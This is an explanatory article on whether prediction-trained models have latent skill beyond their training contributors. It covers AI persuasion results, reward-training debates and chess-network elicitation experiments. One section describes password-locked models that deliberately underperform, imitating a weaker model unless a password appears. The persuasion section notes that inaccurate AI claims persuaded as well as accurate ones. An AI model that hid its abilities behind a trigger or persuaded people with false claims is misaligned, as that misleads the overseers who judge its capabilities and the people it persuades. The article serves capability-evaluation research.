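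The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, it tied with the coached debaters. The systems seem to win mainly by making more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So the experiment shows that the AI is as persuasive as an expert per message and writes at a superhuman rate. The ChessFormers have no such advantage in chess because they make one move per turn, like their opponents.

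In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional canvassers achieved. But about four and a half months later, the researchers found no detectable difference in donations. When they contacted people from the opinion studies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

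Debaters and canvassers are good stand-ins for skilled contributors, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better. It is also unclear what would count as a vote among persuaders. A panel could choose each reply, but nobody in the experiment tried this.

### Did reward training add the skill or reveal it?

The systems behind the mathematics and persuasion results are not base models, because their developers also trained them by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an automatic check of the answer.

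Reward training can produce superhuman skill without prediction training. In 2017, for example, DeepMind trained a Go program without human games by having it play against itself. When a system has had both kinds of training and outperforms experts, either might explain its lead.

Some researchers think that in language models the rewards mostly bring out what is already there. Their main evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each independent sample is right with probability p,

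pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5 percent and a pass@1024 of 99.4 percent.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Reward training raises A to 90 percent but makes the model stop finding B altogether. The average over the two problems is then:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
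|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 37.3% | 96.2% |
| After reward training | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far more useful, yet the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at small k, and the base models solved more at large k. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes good reasoning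 easier to sample but doesn't add new reasoning. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Others dispute this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers that follow from bad reasoning. They counted a sample only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, reward training improved a 32-billion-parameter model at every k up to 1,024. They also cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which reward training raised ordinary pass@k for k up to 1,024. In another study they cite, by Shojaee and colleagues, the usual pattern held for mathematics but not for very complex puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning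 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that reward training can take a model beyond its base. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that the rewards mostly activate latent abilities.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Say that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and that a share p of the attempts is sound. The average advantage of a sound attempt, meaning its reward above the group's average divided by the spread σ of the rewards, is

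(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive, so training makes sound attempts more common. But if p is zero, there is no sound attempt to reward. The proof therefore explains how training strengthens reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, which Yue and colleagues would accept. The disagreement is over whether training ever leads to reasoning that the base model would almost never produce.

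Rare correct samples are weak evidence of latent skill because random guessing can also produce them. One test Yue and colleagues used is AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random would give a pass@1024 of 64 percent. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and one best move, a random player would have a pass@128 of 99 percent.

To check for right answers reached by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest questions. In a set of school arithmetic problems, they looked at 25 that the base model rarely answered correctly, and for 24 of them at least one sample was sound throughout. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. A long sound solution hardly ever arises by chance, so the base models were clearly capable of the necessary steps.

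The models may still have had no way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. To compute pass@k, the examiner checks every sample against an answer key and keeps a right one if there is any. Picking out one sample in 1,024 takes 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024 = 10), which come from the answer key rather than the model. A vote among the samples would discard a right answer that appeared only rarely. Karvonen's skill vector is better evidence of latent skill, because it improved Chess-GPT's play without anyone picking out the good moves.

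This also matters for the new proofs, because a model working with Lean can try many flawed arguments and have the checker reject them. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some of the skill may therefore belong to the combination of model, checker and mathematician, and the model might not show it in an ordinary sample.

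Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, their result doesn't show that those base models were superhuman, since people had already solved the test problems. The result may not extend to the systems of 2026, because the mathematics models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters and received little reward training by current standards. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether training on a larger scale would give a model abilities its base model lacks. If rewards only reveal existing skill in the newer systems too, and a rewarded system can prove what no mathematician had proved, then its base model must already have had superhuman skill. The persuasion study doesn't test this, because it compares finished commercial systems with people, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published a test of the base models on the problems their systems solved.

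## What would a stronger demonstration require?

To show that a text predictor has latent superhuman skill, an experiment has to rule out every simpler explanation of the predictor's success. The table lists eight requirements, the explanation each one rules out, and whether the ChessFormer and Chess-GPT experiments meet it.

| Requirement | Explanation it excludes | ChessFormer | Chess-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
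| Training by prediction alone | Rewards, search or an engine's labels supplied the skill | Yes | Yes |
| A verified cap on contributors' skill | Strong players in the data supplied it | Partly: a rating cap without further checks | No: players of all levels |
| Comparison with a vote and with the best contributor on each input | The model pools opinions or follows the right specialist | No | No |
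| Success where most contributors err | Only scattered mistakes cancel | Not tested | Not tested |
| Success when contributors are strong | Weak players leave easy mistakes to remove | No: no gain at the 1500 cap | No |
| A scorer with no part in training or elicitation | The scorer picked out the good answers | Yes | Partly: games against Stockfish decided the settings |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The model recalls similar cases | Partly: new positions of familiar kinds | Yes: 20 random moves |
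| Elicitation that cannot teach the skill | The method taught what it claims to reveal | Yes: a lower temperature adds no information | Mostly: one fixed vector |

When researchers compare a model with the best contributor on each input, they should choose that contributor beforehand, from results on similar inputs. In a rook endgame, for example, the model would have to beat the player with the best record in other rook endgames. If a thousand people answer a question, someone will probably get it right by luck, and no model can beat a contributor chosen afterwards for being right.

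Outscoring a vote of the contributors doesn't show that a model succeeds where most of them err. It could do so just by playing better in positions where they split evenly, and still repeat every mistake that most of them make.

### Did the method find the skill or teach it?

A method powerful enough to bring out hidden skill may also teach new skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) describe a way to tell the difference. They trained chess networks on Lichess games but withheld the training signal for one skill, replying to check, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves. The networks still read those replies as part of each game but were not penalized for predicting them badly.

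With the king in check, a 64-million-parameter network trained in this way gave 48 percent of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2 percent for a normally trained network. But when there were at least two legal replies, the first network ranked the player's move above the others in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the normal network and 30 percent by chance. The first network's ordinary samples therefore often broke the rules, even though it could rank the legal replies almost as well as a network trained on them.

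The training games for these networks still included replies to check, so Marosi and Antal also trained some networks on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, the networks trained without checks ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 percent for normal networks.

A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two quiet moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. Networks that had never seen a check gave the legal move the higher probability on both boards in 65 percent of pairs at the smallest network size and 78 percent at the largest. Normal networks did so in 93 to 97 percent of pairs, and a ranking that ignored the board would do so in none.

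Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training signal and counted the tokens until a network assigned 60 percent of its probability to legal replies. Starting from the best checkpoint of each run, the network needed at most 0.10 to 0.78 percent of the tokens that a new network of the same size needs. Before restoring the signal, they ran 50 preparatory steps to get the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) working again. Those steps contained no replies to check, but counting them raises the figures to between 3.1 and 7.5 percent. The lower figures better measure how much relevant data the network needed, while the higher ones better measure how much training it needed.

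At first, the network mostly learned that a player must respond to a check. Over the first million tokens, it shifted a third of its probability away from moves that left the king in check, while its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same.

Fast learning does not prove that the skill was already there, because a trained network might learn any new rule quickly. Marosi and Antal therefore used a scrambled version of the same task as a control. In all replies to check, they used one fixed list to swap each move label for another. For example, wherever the right answer had been a certain king move, the network now had to output an unrelated pawn move. New networks needed the same number of tokens, to within 6 percent, to learn either rule. Networks trained from the checkpoints that had missed the training signal needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true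 one.

The sixteenfold ratio between the two rules is better evidence than the small percentages. Sixteen times 0.78 percent is about 12 percent, so when training started from the best checkpoints, even the scrambled rule probably needed far less data than it would in a new network. Some of that reduction must come from knowledge that helps with either rule, such as where the pieces stand, and only the difference between the two rules is specific to replying to check.

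The rest of the training data seems to have supplied much of the skill. The networks also learned from positions where the king was not in check but the player still had to avoid exposing it. When Marosi and Antal withheld the signal for those positions as well, their estimate of the other data's contribution fell by 63 percent. Withholding the signal for random groups of positions reduced the estimate by 33 percent or less.

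None of this shows skill beyond the contributors' own. Everyone who plays on Lichess answers every check legally, and the correct reply in the ranking test was whatever the player had chosen, so a perfect score would only match the players. The 1500 rating was also only a minimum for the players in these games. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of a skill without being trained on examples of it. A demonstration of superhuman skill would need the missing examples to be ones no contributor could have supplied.

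### Skill that researchers hid on purpose

If elicitation fails, the model may lack the skill or the method may be too weak. One way to find out which is to try the method on models whose hidden skill is known. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

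A small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked skill, even when they all came from a restricted part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which needs someone to judge the answers but no demonstrations, also worked in many cases but was less reliable. The more reliable method is harder to use for superhuman skill, because in most subjects nobody can write superhuman demonstrations. Judging superhuman answers is hard too.

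The result with restricted demonstrations suggests another test, which is whether training a model on one kind of problem also improves its answers to other kinds. If it does, that is a sign that the skill was already there, because unlocking part of a complete but locked skill tends to unlock the rest. The chess networks that had never seen a check behaved differently. Marosi and Antal trained one on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. In new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent. In positions where blocking was the only legal answer, that probability fell from 39 to 35 percent.

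Success on locked models may overstate what a method can do, because skill that researchers have suppressed seems easier to recover than skill a model has only half learned. Marosi and Antal compared networks that had never received the signal for replies to check with networks that had learned to reply and then lost the skill, through further training without the signal or through deliberate unlearning. The networks that had never received the signal needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level. After one kind of unlearning, the skill came back within 12 steps of ordinary training, even though the targets included no replies to check, while the networks that had never had the skill hardly changed.

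The difference was much less clear in ordinary text. For subject-verb agreement, networks that had never received the signal needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the others, partly because the removal had not fully worked. Learning speed may therefore be a poor test of hidden skill in language.

A very low score before elicitation isn't strong evidence against hidden skill. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a network on chemical formulas written as text, but withheld the signal for the digits that close a ring of atoms. The network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04 percent. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 36 percent. They also compared pairs of networks that all scored close to the minimum, across chess, formulas and ordinary text. The higher-scoring network learned faster in only 53 percent of pairs, barely above chance. Progress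 on the rest of the training data correctly predicted which network would learn faster in 77 percent of pairs.

### A chess test from start to finish

Chess is still the best place to try all eight requirements together, because the networks need little compute and the scoring is reliable. The following design uses existing methods.

The data would be three equal-sized sets of Lichess blitz games, with rating caps of 1000, 1500 and 2000. To verify the caps, the researchers would keep only players with several hundred earlier games, and drop anyone who rose clearly above the cap in the following year or whose account Lichess closed for using an engine. They should not remove games just because the moves look too good, since that would also remove the players' best games.

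Some strong players would still go undetected in the training data. To measure their effect, the researchers could train extra networks on datasets in which 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the games are by much stronger players. If 1 percent makes no difference, a few undetected experts cannot explain a large gain.

Each cap would need at least three networks with different random starting weights. A thousand games by one network measure that network precisely, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. The researchers would also need two kinds of control network:

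- Locked networks learn from players of all levels and then learn to play like someone rated 1000 unless a password appears. Their hidden skill is known, so they show what the elicitation method can find.
- Untrained networks of the same size go through the same elicitation. Any skill they end up with came from the method.

The researchers would then measure visible skill against people rated at the cap. If the network's true expected score is E and draws are ignored, its score should exceed one half by two standard errors after about

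n = 4E(1 − E) / (E − ½)²

games. A test with exactly that many games would still miss a real advantage about half the time, because the measured score is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. To detect the advantage four times out of five, the researchers need roughly twice as many games.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Games for two standard errors | Games to detect it four times out of five |
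|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 0.76 | 11 | 22 |
| 100 points | 0.64 | About 50 | About 100 |
| 50 points | 0.57 | About 190 | About 390 |
| 20 points | 0.53 | About 1,200 | About 2,400 |

Draws reduce the spread of results, so if 30 percent of games between nearly equal players end in a draw, the test needs about 30 percent fewer games than it would with no draws.

These numbers are valid only if the games are independent. At a temperature near 0, a network makes the same move whenever it reaches the same position, so two such networks play the same game every time they start from the same position. Mészáros and colleagues avoided this by starting their standard chess games from openings in a reference work and having each player take White in half the games.

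Having the network play people directly is also better than estimating its rating from games against Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues quote published estimates of 1570 to 1720 for one Stockfish level, and a range that wide could hide a 100-point advantage. The network should take about as long over its moves as a person does, so that it doesn't win on the clock.

### Positions where the whole group goes wrong

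Match results cannot distinguish latent skill from pooling, so the most important part of the test uses single positions. The researchers would recruit 25 players just below the cap and have each independently choose a move in about 400 positions. A human-move predictor trained on separate games could help find positions where many people are likely to blunder. If the panel's most popular move were a blunder in half of the 400 positions, there would be 200 in which a vote gives the wrong answer.

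Some of those positions will be on the list only because this panel was unlucky. Another 25 players of the same strength might vote for the right move in some of them, so a model that did only as well would not have shown unusual skill. A second panel therefore has to vote on the same 200 positions, and the model has to beat its result. If the second panel is right in 10 percent of the positions and the model's true rate is 20 percent, 200 positions are enough to detect the difference about four times out of five. Detecting a true rate of 15 percent as reliably would take about 700 positions. With 200, the two panels make 15,000 choices, or 125 hours of work at half a minute each.

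Each position should have only one sound move. Otherwise, a method that merely steers the network away from popular moves could look like elicitation. If a position has 30 legal moves and the most popular one is unsound, choosing at random among the other 29 finds a sound move 3 percent of the time when only one is sound, and 24 percent of the time when seven are.

The novelty claim needs even larger panels. If none of 25 players finds a move, up to 11 percent of similar players could still find it, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of 100 players finds it, that upper limit falls to 3 percent.

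The researchers would use a separate set of positions to choose the elicitation method and all its settings, then run it once on the 200. They could use a skill vector computed from the weaker and stronger players within the capped data, so it contains nothing from players above the cap. Or they could retrain a small part of the network on an engine's moves. Retraining could easily teach new skill, so with this method they would also run Marosi and Antal's scrambled control, which relabels the same engine moves using a fixed list, and would train on some kinds of tactics and test on others. They would repeat the whole comparison in positions that follow 20 random moves, with new panels, because people also play worse in unfamiliar positions.

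They should publish their interpretation of each possible result before they start:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The network beats players at the cap but does no better than the panel's vote | Pooling explains the gain |
| At a low temperature, the network finds sound moves that both panels miss | Visible skill beyond a vote |
| The network repeats the panels' errors in ordinary play, but elicitation finds the sound move at least twice as often as the second panel does | Evidence for latent skill above the contributors, if the controls hold |
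| The network learns the scrambled labels from as few examples as the true ones | The retraining probably taught the skill |
| Elicitation works on the locked networks but not on the capped ones | Evidence against latent skill that this method could find |
| Elicitation fails on both | No conclusion |
| The gain appears at the 1000 cap but not at 2000 | No support for superhuman skill in models of expert text |

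Even a positive result at a cap of 2000 would be about strong amateurs, not the best players in the world. Raising the cap would make the test harder to run, because fewer people play at that level and recruiting 50 of them would be difficult.

### Language models that stop at a date

In language, the most reliable way to limit what contributors know is to use only text written before a certain date. For example, nobody writing before 1931 could have read Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. If a model trained only on text from before 1931 reached the same result, it would have gone beyond every contributor, not just the average one.

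Several groups have recently built models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It proposes testing whether models like this can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

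The early results are modest. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 example programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after their cutoff, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few, and larger models solved more. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A mathematician of 1930 with the same examples could probably have done this, so this result is not evidence of skill above the contributors' own.

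The most famous proposal, and a harder one, comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model with a training cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) endorses such tests and mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. The model *GPT-1905* has an even earlier cutoff, and its training text includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity.

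A single discovery makes a poor test, even if a success would be impressive. Almost everyone expects failure, and success could come from one leaked document. The person asking also knows the answer, so the question may contain hints. Einstein had published some of the central ideas of general relativity by 1911, so the data would already include much of the best contributor's reasoning.

Several hundred smaller findings would be more informative. The researchers could pair a true version of each one with a false version, as in BrainBench. About 200 independent pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent from guessing, and about 800 would be enough at 55 percent. But the contributors could also have predicted some of the findings, so beating chance is too low a standard.

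For a cutoff in 1930, researchers would have no panel to ask, so they would have to collect the predictions that scientists published at the time. Continental drift is a useful example. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, most geologists still rejected it in 1930, and most had accepted it by about 1970. A model that favoured drift in 1930 would have been right on a question that most contributors got wrong. It would not have met the novelty claim, because Wegener had already proposed drift.

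With a recent training cutoff, researchers could compare a model with a panel of living specialists. They could freeze a base model today, have it and the specialists predict the results of experiments now under way, and score both later. They could also take a vote among the specialists and compare the model with the best specialist in each field. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives some reason to expect limited success. Giving current models more of the relevant earlier research improved their forecasts of later scientific events, but a large shortfall remained. Those models have had training beyond prediction, though, so the result doesn't show what prediction training alone can do.

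### Leaks from the future

Later text can get past a cutoff when the dates in a library catalogue are wrong. Levine and colleagues built a model with a cutoff of 1930, but it still reproduces some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. They name misdated documents and modern introductions to old books as typical sources of leaks. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way catalogues date journals. Catalogues may list a journal under the year of its first issue, so later volumes passed their filter.

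Tests for leaks can also underestimate them. When asked about 1,168 events from after 1913, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for only one, or about 0.1 percent. But it did so for only 6.2 percent of earlier events, most of which were presumably in its data. If it recalls leaked events equally rarely, its data contain about 16 times as many as the test found. A more capable model would be more interesting to test, but it would also recall more of the leaked events, making leaks a bigger problem.

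Another common check measures how surprising descriptions of events are to the model. For both models, surprise rises around the cutoff, while for a modern model it stays roughly level. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, shows that such a rise is not enough to confirm a cutoff. Surprise also rose for other models of old text whose data didn't end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the work used for the test.

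A better check is to train a series of models with different data cutoffs. If accuracy on a finding jumps only in models whose data extend past its publication, those models are probably recalling it. If models with earlier cutoffs are already more accurate than the experts, and the documents contain no leak, that is evidence of prediction. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes two such series with yearly cutoffs, one for 2011 to 2022 and one for 1999 to 2024, though most of the models are small.

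*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tried a less demanding version with an existing model, GPT-4.1. It had the model propose astronomy research questions as if writing at various past dates, then checked whether later papers answered them. If the model had relied on its memory of those papers, its results should have been worse for dates after its training data ended. In the simplest procedure, they were not. But most of those questions were so broad that researchers would have worked on them anyway, so the test would probably have detected only the strongest effects of memory.

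The wording of the test matters as well. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, and a modern model's fell from 66 to 54 percent. Testing a historical model in today's English would therefore underestimate its ability.

### What it costs to start from nothing

Researchers cannot save money by starting from an existing model, because its training data already contains the answers. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training GPT-1905, with 3.29 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the talkie model took about 2 × 10²², or 25 times as many. The largest of the chess networks that Marosi and Antal trained on games without a check took around 4 × 10¹⁷, so the compute used for talkie could train more than 40,000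 networks of that size.

A more basic limit is the supply and quality of old text. Software has to transcribe it from scanned pages and makes many errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text is only 30 percent as efficient as training on careful human transcriptions, and that simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which should be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be unlikely to do superhuman science, so its failure would be weak evidence about today's largest models.

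### Writers of limited competence

The closest match to a ChessFormer would be a language model trained only on text by weak writers. Programming contests are a good source of training data, since they rate every participant and check every solution with hidden tests. Researchers could train a model on the programs of low-rated participants and see whether it solves problems that none of them solved.

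Skill is harder to keep out of a collection of beginners' programs than out of chess games. Beginners copy from textbooks and better programmers, and in recent years they have also copied from AI systems, so the collection should include only programs written before 2022. The programs also contain too little text to teach a model a natural language. The obvious solution is to train the model first on general text with all programming removed.

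Marosi and Antal's results suggest that skill, rather than facts, would get through such a filter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text with 97 percent of the material about Rust, a programming language, removed. It still predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model, and 18 percent of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45 percent. It had presumably learned much of this from text by experts in other programming languages. To cap a model's programming skill, researchers would probably also have to filter out text by the more competent writers on logic and mathematics, and it isn't clear how many other subjects they would have to filter.

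### Worlds with known laws

In an invented world, the researchers write all the contributors themselves, so the cap on the contributors' skill is exact and no outside text can contain the answers. Abreu and colleagues used such a world to study how models combine facts. They created each false belief by replacing one name in a true statement with another of the same type, such as one country with another. A study of latent skill would instead need most experts to hold the same false belief and the truth to be a law that no expert knows.

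For example, researchers could test the argument about Brahe's journal with a program that simulates a moon whose eclipses follow a complicated rule and 100 astronomers who record them. The astronomers write down the dates correctly, but they all believe that an eclipse comes every 19 days and base their forecasts on that rule. A model trained on their writing should repeat the 19-day rule when it continues one of their forecasts. If it gives the correct dates when it continues a record of observations from a period that nobody described, it has learned something about the moon that no astronomer knew.

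Two control worlds would help interpret the result. In one, a few astronomers know the true rule. This tests whether a network of that size can learn the rule at all. In the other, the astronomers adjust their records to fit the 19-day rule, so the model cannot recover the true rule from the text. If the model still gives the correct dates there, information about the true rule has leaked into the experiment.

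*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws, and argues that either outcome would be valuable. If models discover laws in invented worlds but make no comparable discoveries in the real one, the obstacle may be the state of physics rather than AI. A positive result would still depend on how the researchers built the world, since they might choose a law that networks learn easily. Such a result would show that prediction training can produce knowledge that none of the contributors have, but not that any existing language model has such knowledge about medicine or physics.
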